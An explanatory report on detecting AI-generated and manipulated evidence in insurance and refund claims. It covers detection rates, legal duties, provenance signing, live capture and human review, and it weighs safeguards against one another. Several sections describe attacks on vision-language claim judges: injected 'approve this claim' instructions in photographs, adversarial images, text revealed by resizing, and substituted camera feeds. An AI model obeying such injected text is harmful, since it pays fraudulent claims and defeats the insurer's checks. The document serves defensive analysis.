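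People are fairly good at knowing when they might be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose from about 30% when participants rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7. Participants also chose "unsure" 146 times, and 64% of those pictures were real. Three of the four models never chose it, and GPT-5.1 chose it for only nine of 1,400 images. An insurer that relies on a model to flag uncertain cases may therefore get very few flags.

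Claims that the software approves get no second look. In the worked example, the average model passes about 9,440 claims, of which 161 (1.7%) are false. That is barely below the 2% the insurer started with, so a pass from this model is almost no evidence that a claim is honest. If nobody checks these claims later, only the detection rate limits the losses, however high the genuine-pass rate is. If all 200 false claims used GPT Image 2, which the average model detected 8% of the time, the insurer would pay 184 of them.

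Missed fakes can also hurt honest people when the submitter is claiming against another customer. IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) describes a guest who had to contest a bill based on a photograph of a flooded toilet that the host had allegedly generated with AI. Airbnb later rejected the host's request for payment. In a dispute like this, accepting the photograph by default is no safer than rejecting it.

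### Genuine pictures dismissed as AI

In September 2026, O'Hanlon reported a warning from Sarah Durkin of the loss adjuster Woodgate & Clark that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI-generated. Her warning fits a wider growth in suspicion among insurers and the public. *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* (Baluch, 2026) reports that insurers increasingly question whether claimants' photographs are real. *No, the fatal Mount Maunganui landslide was not AI* (The Spinoff, 2026) describes TikTok users who assumed that real footage of a deadly landslide in New Zealand was AI-generated.

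Honest people who submit receipts may be especially likely to be wrongly suspected of faking them. Participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues called 51% of genuine receipts synthetic, compared with 28% of genuine photographs of product defects. They also missed only 29% of the fake receipts, compared with 35% of all the fakes, so they seem to have been more suspicious of receipts in general. They were probably also more suspicious than people are in everyday life, because the researchers had told them that some images might be AI-generated, and half the images were.

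There doesn't seem to be a published case in which an insurer wrongly refused a claim because software labelled a genuine photograph as AI-generated. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because customers may never learn why an insurer became suspicious.

The closest case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3332271*, involves photo metadata. A British couple complained that the insurer UKI had recorded a fraud marker against them, and said that a lender had declined their mortgage because of it. The ombudsman provisionally found that metadata alone wasn't enough to show that fraud was more likely than not, and proposed that UKI remove the marker and pay £300. UKI disagreed. A detector's score is also a single technical sign, so an insurer that relied on a score alone could expect a similar objection.

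In another dispute, the insurer Protector applied its fraud exclusion after a customer transferred repair quotations into a different format. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5955441*, an investigator agreed that Protector had reason to ask questions but recommended upholding the complaint. The investigator found no sign that the customer had tried to gain money from the change, or that Protector had tried to contact the builder. Software that looks for edited documents could correctly flag these quotations as altered, even though the change was harmless.

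The Financial Ombudsman Service says in *DRN 5957962* that an insurer alleging fraud needs "clear strong proof", and that a list of concerns and discrepancies will rarely be enough. Only 7% of the average model's flags are right, so a flag from it falls far short of that standard.

### What do insurers and shops owe a claimant?

The UK has the most recent general rules. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions based on personal data without meaningful human involvement. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. These duties also apply to decisions made on a company's behalf, so an insurer can't avoid them by using a supplier's model. Stricter rules apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as medical records, so they could affect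 health and travel claims.

Whether a refused claim counts as "significant" depends on its effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) in March. It lists the denial of insurance among the financial effects to consider and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant. Refusing to pay for a flooded kitchen would probably qualify, while refusing a £10 refund might not. Under the draft, a company that can't reliably tell which people a decision would seriously affect should give everyone the safeguards.

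Under the draft, review of a flagged claim counts as meaningful human involvement if a trained reviewer examines the evidence before the decision takes effect and has the authority to change it. Spot checks don't count, and neither does a review that happens only after a customer challenges a refusal. An insurer that refuses flagged claims automatically and reviews only the appeals is therefore making solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence of inconsistent practice among companies.

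The details could still change. In a report dated 13 November, the ICO (2026) described its code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. But in October it warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously, according to Hodge (2026) in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

British insurers have further duties that don't apply to shops. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers* requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. Neither this rule nor Section 80 sets a minimum accuracy for a model that judges photographs. The FCA said in July 2026 that its approach to AI relies on the existing Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for customers, and the existing Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives accountable.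 In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both to remain unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Insurance Times reports that the regulator has also criticised insurers for weak oversight of third parties, which could include detector suppliers.

EU law generally restricts solely automated decisions. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the UK's earlier Article 22 largely prohibited such decisions when they had serious effects, and calls the EU's General Data Protection Regulation "very similar". The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* lists the exceptions under the earlier UK version, which allowed decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Companies also had to give people information and a simple way to request human intervention or challenge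 the decision. An EU insurer should expect broadly the same conditions for automatic refusals. Like the new UK rules, these conditions aren't specific to photographs.

In the United States, state law governs most insurance claims. The Tennessee, Kentucky and Vermont bulletins on aerial images are unusually specific about pictures, but they don't cover photographs from customers or refunds from online shops. Debevoise warns insurers that denying a claim entirely can lead to a bad-faith dispute, in which they may owe more than the policy provides, and that regulators may take an interest if their controls flag legitimate claims. State laws often require insurers to report fraud, and Debevoise cites section 405(a) of New York's Insurance Law. An insurer that treated every flag from the average model as fraud could report 519 honest people along with 39 dishonest ones.

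## What safeguards can be added around the model?

A shop that uses a model to judge refund claims from photographs can ask for ones that are harder to fake, check each claim against records that the customer can't edit, and limit how much the model decides. It can combine these safeguards with defences of the model's own perception, such as PDA.

### What does a signed photograph prove?

Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it. The camera calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image data and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. The shop can use a matching public key to check whether anyone has changed the data. If a customer adds a crack to a signed photograph of an intact phone, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

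The best-known standard for recording a file's origin and history is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes it. C2PA software attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that can list the device, later edits and any use of AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and image generators also attach manifests to their output.

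A manifest can carry a valid signature and still contain false statements. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature shows which key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker may also be able to replace a manifest with one that contains different statements. The shop therefore has to check whose key signed the photograph's manifest, because a camera maker's key is better evidence than one the customer controls.

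*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical, noting that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity". The specifications guarantee only that software can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to certain parts of the file, not that the camera and the checking software agree on the time. This is a serious gap for insurance because a claim can depend on whether the damage happened before or after the policy began.

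A customer can also use a signing camera to photograph a fake displayed on a screen, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take that picture. Software can look for signs of a screen in the photo. This check is more useful for damage than for receipts, since people with a cracked phone in front of them have little reason to photograph a picture of it.

Most photographs will arrive without a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it, so a missing manifest is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose 2% of photographs are fake, and a valid camera signature comes with 5% of the genuine ones and none of the fakes. A missing signature then raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 2% to only 2.1%.

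Microsoft has studied ways to make these records survive. An interview in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* says that linking a C2PA manifest to an invisible watermark can give relatively high confidence in a picture's origin. But The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that 40 of the combinations of signals in the study gave lower confidence or no reliable conclusion. It also describes "reversal attacks", which make fakes look authentic or authentic pictures look fake. Someone in a dispute over damage could use such an attack to make the other side's authentic photograph look fake. Paoli's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reports that the study recommends that online platforms preserve C2PA data in uploaded files. A shop can preserve this data on its own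 site by storing the original file.

A shop that accepted only signed originals would stop most generated pictures and most pictures altered after capture to mislead the model. It would still accept a picture of a friend's broken phone, or one with a written instruction beside the phone. It would also turn away honest customers whose cameras don't sign pictures.

### Marks on generated pictures

The opposite approach is to mark pictures that didn't come from a camera. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The December deadline applies to any of the six generators in *FraudBench* that their makers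 offer in the EU, since all six were available by May.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that helps providers comply. The code calls for marks that are robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", so it may allow marks that people can remove.

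Checking for a mark takes very little effort and should catch careless cheats. It won't catch those who remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one, and it doesn't help against the other three kinds of attack. The last deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many marks survive an ordinary upload.

A mark also isn't proof of fraud, because an honest customer might use an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a real crack. The shop should respond by asking for the original picture.

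### Photographs taken on request

A shop can require customers to take the photograph inside its own app, which opens the camera and doesn't accept files from the phone's gallery. This blocks old photographs and ones the customer has already edited. Like a signature, it doesn't stop anyone from photographing a screen, a staged scene or a note addressed to the model. Fixed vehicle scanners go further, because the customer doesn't control the camera.

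The app can also make requests that the customer can't predict, such as a view from the left, a short video while turning the phone over, or a photograph with today's claim number written on paper beside the crack. Suppose the app picks three requests at random from a list of 20, and a cheat has prepared convincing pictures for five of them. The chance that those five include all three requests is

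(5 × 4 × 3) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.9%

An honest customer with the phone to hand can answer any of the 20.

The calculation assumes the cheat has to prepare the pictures in advance. A generator that produces a good reply within the time limit removes most of the shop's advantage. The shop could shorten the limit, but honest customers also need time to find the phone and upload a video over a slow connection.

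There is little evidence on generated replies. Zhang and colleagues interviewed people in Chinese e-commerce, and platform workers told them that fakes tend to be inconsistent from one angle to the next because the generator doesn't reproduce every detail. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2021 program that detected altered faces in video with 92% accuracy by looking for such inconsistencies. That is weak evidence that the same approach would work on a current generator's video of a cracked phone.

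Zhang and colleagues note that fraudsters get around live checks by taking control of the phone's camera or feeding a video into the operating system in place of the camera's footage. An app that can't detect this will treat the substitute as live. Secure camera hardware would help, but they think it would be difficult to require in refund disputes, where many buyers already refuse to send a video.

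They propose a different kind of anchor, a random pattern or a code unique to the shipment, which the seller puts on the package and the buyer must include in the photograph. They argue that people can't easily imitate such a mark without having seen it. But a dishonest buyer has the real package, and can photograph the intact phone beside the genuine code and then add a crack to the image, or place the code beside a friend's broken phone. A code fixed permanently to the phone itself would prevent only the second trick.

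### Has somebody sent this picture before?

Duplicate search compares a new photo with those in earlier claims. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. Search systems also use a perceptual fingerprint, a code that stays similar when the photo is resized or compressed.

This is one of the few image checks that work on genuine but misleading photographs, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone edited them. It caught the appraiser who reused 170 photographs, and it could catch the same damaged car in claims to several insurers. It is weaker when someone generates a new picture for every claim, though some features may still repeat. The Chinese merchants have found identical backgrounds and defects by comparing pictures in group chats.

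Large collections produce false matches. If two unrelated photographs had matching fingerprints once in a billion comparisons, a new photograph would have a 45% chance of at least one false match in a collection of 600 million images, about the size of Verisk's. According to The Decoder, Microsoft recommends that only forensic specialists receive possible fingerprint matches. A claims department can be less strict because an employee can compare the two pictures side by side, which is much easier than deciding whether a single picture is fake.

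Companies would catch more duplicates if they shared their photo collections, but 10 of the 29 people in the Chinese interviews thought privacy rules were an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues suggest exchanging image fingerprints instead of photographs. A platform could then learn that a picture had appeared in a claim to another company without receiving the customer's personal data.

### Links between accounts

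A shop can also look for connections between the people who make claims. Platform workers and merchants in the same interviews described bulk orders placed from several accounts, and groups of accounts that shared one shipping address. These signals don't depend on the photograph, so they can expose a repeat offender no matter which of the four kinds of attack they use. They help much less with a first false claim from an ordinary customer. Families and neighbours also share addresses, and a platform worker said that fraudsters switch devices and networks to avoid being linked.

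The most detailed test on refund evidence is Evi-VN, which Tao and colleagues released in October 2026. It uses graph models, which classify each claim partly by its connections to others, and it works in four steps:

1. Several graph models judge the training claims. The system labels a claim "hard" if enough of them are wrong or unsure.
2. Another model learns to recognise hard claims from their images and text.
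3. For those claims only, a further model uses the images and text to estimate the probability of fraud.
4. The system links each hard claim to an artificial "fraud" or "honest" point in the network, with a stronger link for a more confident estimate. A graph model then judges the claims again, and a small final model combines the scores.

*FraudBench* has no network of claims, so Tao and colleagues built one for each of its six generators. They linked claims that shared a user, an item or a location. Each network had 802 claims with genuine damage and 988 with fake damage, and the graph models received only the number of links of each type. The table shows results averaged over the six networks. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

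| Evidence and method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Links, one graph model | 82.8% | 0.844 |
| Links, five graph models combined | 82.8% | 0.844 |
| Images only | 75.8% | 0.859 |
| Review text only | 92.2% | 0.993 |
| Links averaged with the estimate from images and text | 95.3% | 0.987 |
| Evi-VN | 97.8% | 0.997 |

The near-perfect AUC came mostly from the review text. Tao and colleagues say the generated reviews are easy to separate from real complaints, and they attribute the score to the way the dataset was built. Yan and colleagues had found that the same kind of text barely helped vision-language models, so those models apparently made little use of a strong clue. A shop can't count on that clue, because dishonest customers may write the complaint themselves instead of generating it.

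Even the 82.8% from links alone may partly reflect how the researchers collected the reviews, since the fake claims began as photographs of undamaged items. Tao and colleagues also used only one data split and one random seed, and the same genuine claims appear in all six networks. The experiment is good evidence that a system can combine several kinds of information, but weak evidence about how well account links expose real refund fraud.

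### Asking the issuer and taking the goods back

The strongest check on a document is to get the information from whoever issued it. With the applicant's permission, a lender can request statements from the bank instead of accepting the applicant's copies. If the bank's figures go straight into the lender's software, forged numbers, altered images and hidden instructions in the applicant's file have no effect. The lender has to find the bank's contact details independently, because a forger can print a false phone number on a statement. Some issuers won't answer, and confirmation doesn't prove everything. For example, a restaurant may confirm that a receipt is real without knowing who paid.

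For goods, the equivalent safeguard is a physical return. Inspecting the phone before the shop pays would reveal that it is intact, even if the buyer sent a convincing generated photograph of a crack. It would also make adversarial examples and injected instructions pointless. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that platforms often refund buyers before the goods arrive, and that some buyers send back counterfeits. Serial numbers help detect counterfeits, but an inspection may not show whether the buyer dropped the phone after delivery.

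Returns also cost money when a claim is honest. One participant said that if a platform accepts a quality complaint about a used item, the merchant loses the postage both ways and can't resell the item. Returning mouldy fruit makes no sense. A shop could require returns only for expensive goods and a random sample of cheaper ones. But sampling deters little fraud if the only consequence of getting caught is a refused refund.

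### Let the model read and ordinary code decide

The shop can reduce the damage from a wrong answer by not asking the model for a verdict. The model instead fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code applies the refund rules. The code never passes the customer's words to the part of the system that pays. For the cracked phone, the form might look like this:

| The model reports | The code compares it with | If they don't match |
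|---|---|---|
| Serial number in the photograph | The number the shop shipped | Ask for another photograph |
| Type and colour of product | The order | Send to an employee |
| Screen: cracked, intact or can't tell | Nothing | Follow the rule for that answer and price |

The code takes the refund amount from the order, so nothing in the photograph can raise it. The model's output has no field for approving a claim, so an injected command to "approve this claim" can't do so directly. But the command or an adversarial example could still make the model enter "cracked". Chen and colleagues demonstrated this risk with images that made models call a tool with exactly the details the researchers had chosen.

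The form therefore gives the most protection in fields that the code can check against an independent record, which exists for the serial number but not for the crack. A free-text "notes" field would weaken the design if another model later read it, because the notes could contain an injected command.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of this design on refund or insurance claims, but the design has practical advantages. An employee can read the rules, change a price limit without retraining anything, and tell an honest customer which check failed.

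### Why four models may be worth little more than one

Another option is to take a majority vote among several models, but this can make detection worse. The table shows the expected results for three models that each match the *FraudBench* average, if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 5% |
| Flag if at least two of three agree | 10% | 1% |
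| Flag if any of three does | 48% | 15% |

These models usually judge fakes to be real, and a majority vote makes that answer more likely. Flagging evidence when any single vote calls it fake catches more fakes but also accuses more honest customers.

Real models also make many of the same mistakes, so a vote changes less than the table suggests. If n equally accurate raters have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces chance errors about as much as averaging

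n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. Tan and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between their four models. By this formula, the four are worth only 1.1 to 1.3 independent models.

In Evi-VN, Tao and colleagues found that combining five graph models was no more accurate than using one to check refund claims, because all five received the same few facts about each claim. In their test on Twitter bots, where each account had hundreds of features, combining 13 models raised accuracy from 86% to 91%. They got a large improvement on the refund claims only when they added new evidence from images and text.

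Weaknesses that models share matter most when somebody exploits them deliberately. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial examples without access to six commercial models, and the examples still worked on all six, so adding another model may give little protection against such attacks. Injected instructions transfer less reliably between models, so a second model from another company is probably more useful against those.

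A specialised detector adds more variety because it looks for traces in the pixels that a vision-language model tends to overlook. However, flagging a claim when either tool does also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with 200 fakes, adding Gemini 3 Flash to ForgeLens in this way would catch 181 fakes instead of 170, but flag 590 honest claimants instead of 421, assuming the tools' errors are independent. The addition would be worth more if Gemini 3 Flash caught fakes from the generator whose images ForgeLens usually misses.

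The insurer should also keep the detector's score and the vision-language model's answer separate until the end. Tests by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a wrong verdict from a tool can mislead a model that was right on its own. If the model receives the detector's score before it answers, the insurer may be counting the detector's result twice.

### Do reviewers correct the model or defer to it?

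People can correct some of a model's errors because they tend to make different ones. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. By the formula above, a person and a model together are equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters, while two models are equivalent to 1.1 or 1.2. A reviewer is even more useful against adversarial examples, since an intact phone still looks intact to a person. Reviewers can also notice visible instructions, but they can't see text that appears only after resizing unless they are shown the resized image the model received.

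But Tan and colleagues compared verdicts that people and the model reached separately. Their comparison shows which errors people could correct, but not whether they would still correct them after seeing the model's answer. There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, among people who review claims photographs.

Zhang and colleagues list automation bias among the obstacles they found in interviews with Chinese merchants and platform workers, but their examples mostly concern software that settles claims by itself. By contrast, one platform worker said that staff review the software's flags before they contact customers, and one merchant judges the picture first and uses the software only when still unsure.

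Other interviewees described working conditions that would make deference easy. One worker said of a heavy daily caseload, "we simply do not have time to analyze what is going on". Another loses a bonus for responding too slowly, and a third said nobody gets a reward for stopping a fraud. One worker was told in training to be vigilant, but not how to recognise a fake.

Deferring to the model's flags could do a lot of harm. In the example of 10,000 claims, reviewers who judged every ForgeLens flag for themselves wrongly refused 87 honest claims. If they accepted the flag half the time without judging it themselves, they would wrongly refuse 254. They would also reject more fakes, 134 instead of 98, so a manager who looked only at the amount of fraud stopped would think they had improved.

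An insurer can reduce how much reviewers defer to the model by having them record their own verdict before they see the model's. To measure this, the insurer can add old claims with known outcomes to the queue, some with a deliberately wrong model verdict, and count how often reviewers overturn the wrong verdicts and the right ones. Reviewers also need evidence the model didn't have.

### Which safeguards stop which attacks?

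The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each safeguard works and on the evidence above. Nobody has tested all the safeguards on the same set of claims.

| Safeguard | Fabricated evidence | Altered perception | Inserted instructions | Genuine but misleading material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed originals only | Mostly, except photographs of screens | Mostly, if the change came after capture | No | No |
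| Check for AI marks | Only if the mark survives | No | No | No |
| Live capture in an app | Partly; screens and substituted video get through | Partly, for the same reasons | No, if the text is in the scene | Stops old files, not staged scenes |
| Unpredictable requests | Partly; weaker as generators get faster | Partly; each new picture needs its own changes | No | Partly, if the request identifies the item |
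| Duplicate search | Reused pictures only | Reused pictures only | Reused pictures only | Reused pictures only |
| Account and device links | Repeat offenders | Repeat offenders | Repeat offenders | Repeat offenders |
| Confirmation with the issuer | Yes, for documents | Yes, for documents | Yes, if the issuer's data replaces the file | Partly; may not show who paid |
| Physical return before payment | Yes, if someone inspects the item | Yes, if someone inspects the item | Yes, if someone inspects the item | Partly; the buyer may have caused the damage |
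| Fixed form and ordinary code | Little | Only in fields with an independent record | Blocks a direct verdict, not a false entry | Partly, through the same records |
| Vote among several models | Little; a majority may catch fewer | Little | Partly | No |
| Specialised detector | Partly; depends on the generator | Not its purpose | No | No |
| Human review | Partly | Mostly, if the reviewer opens the file | Mostly, if the text is visible | Only with other records |
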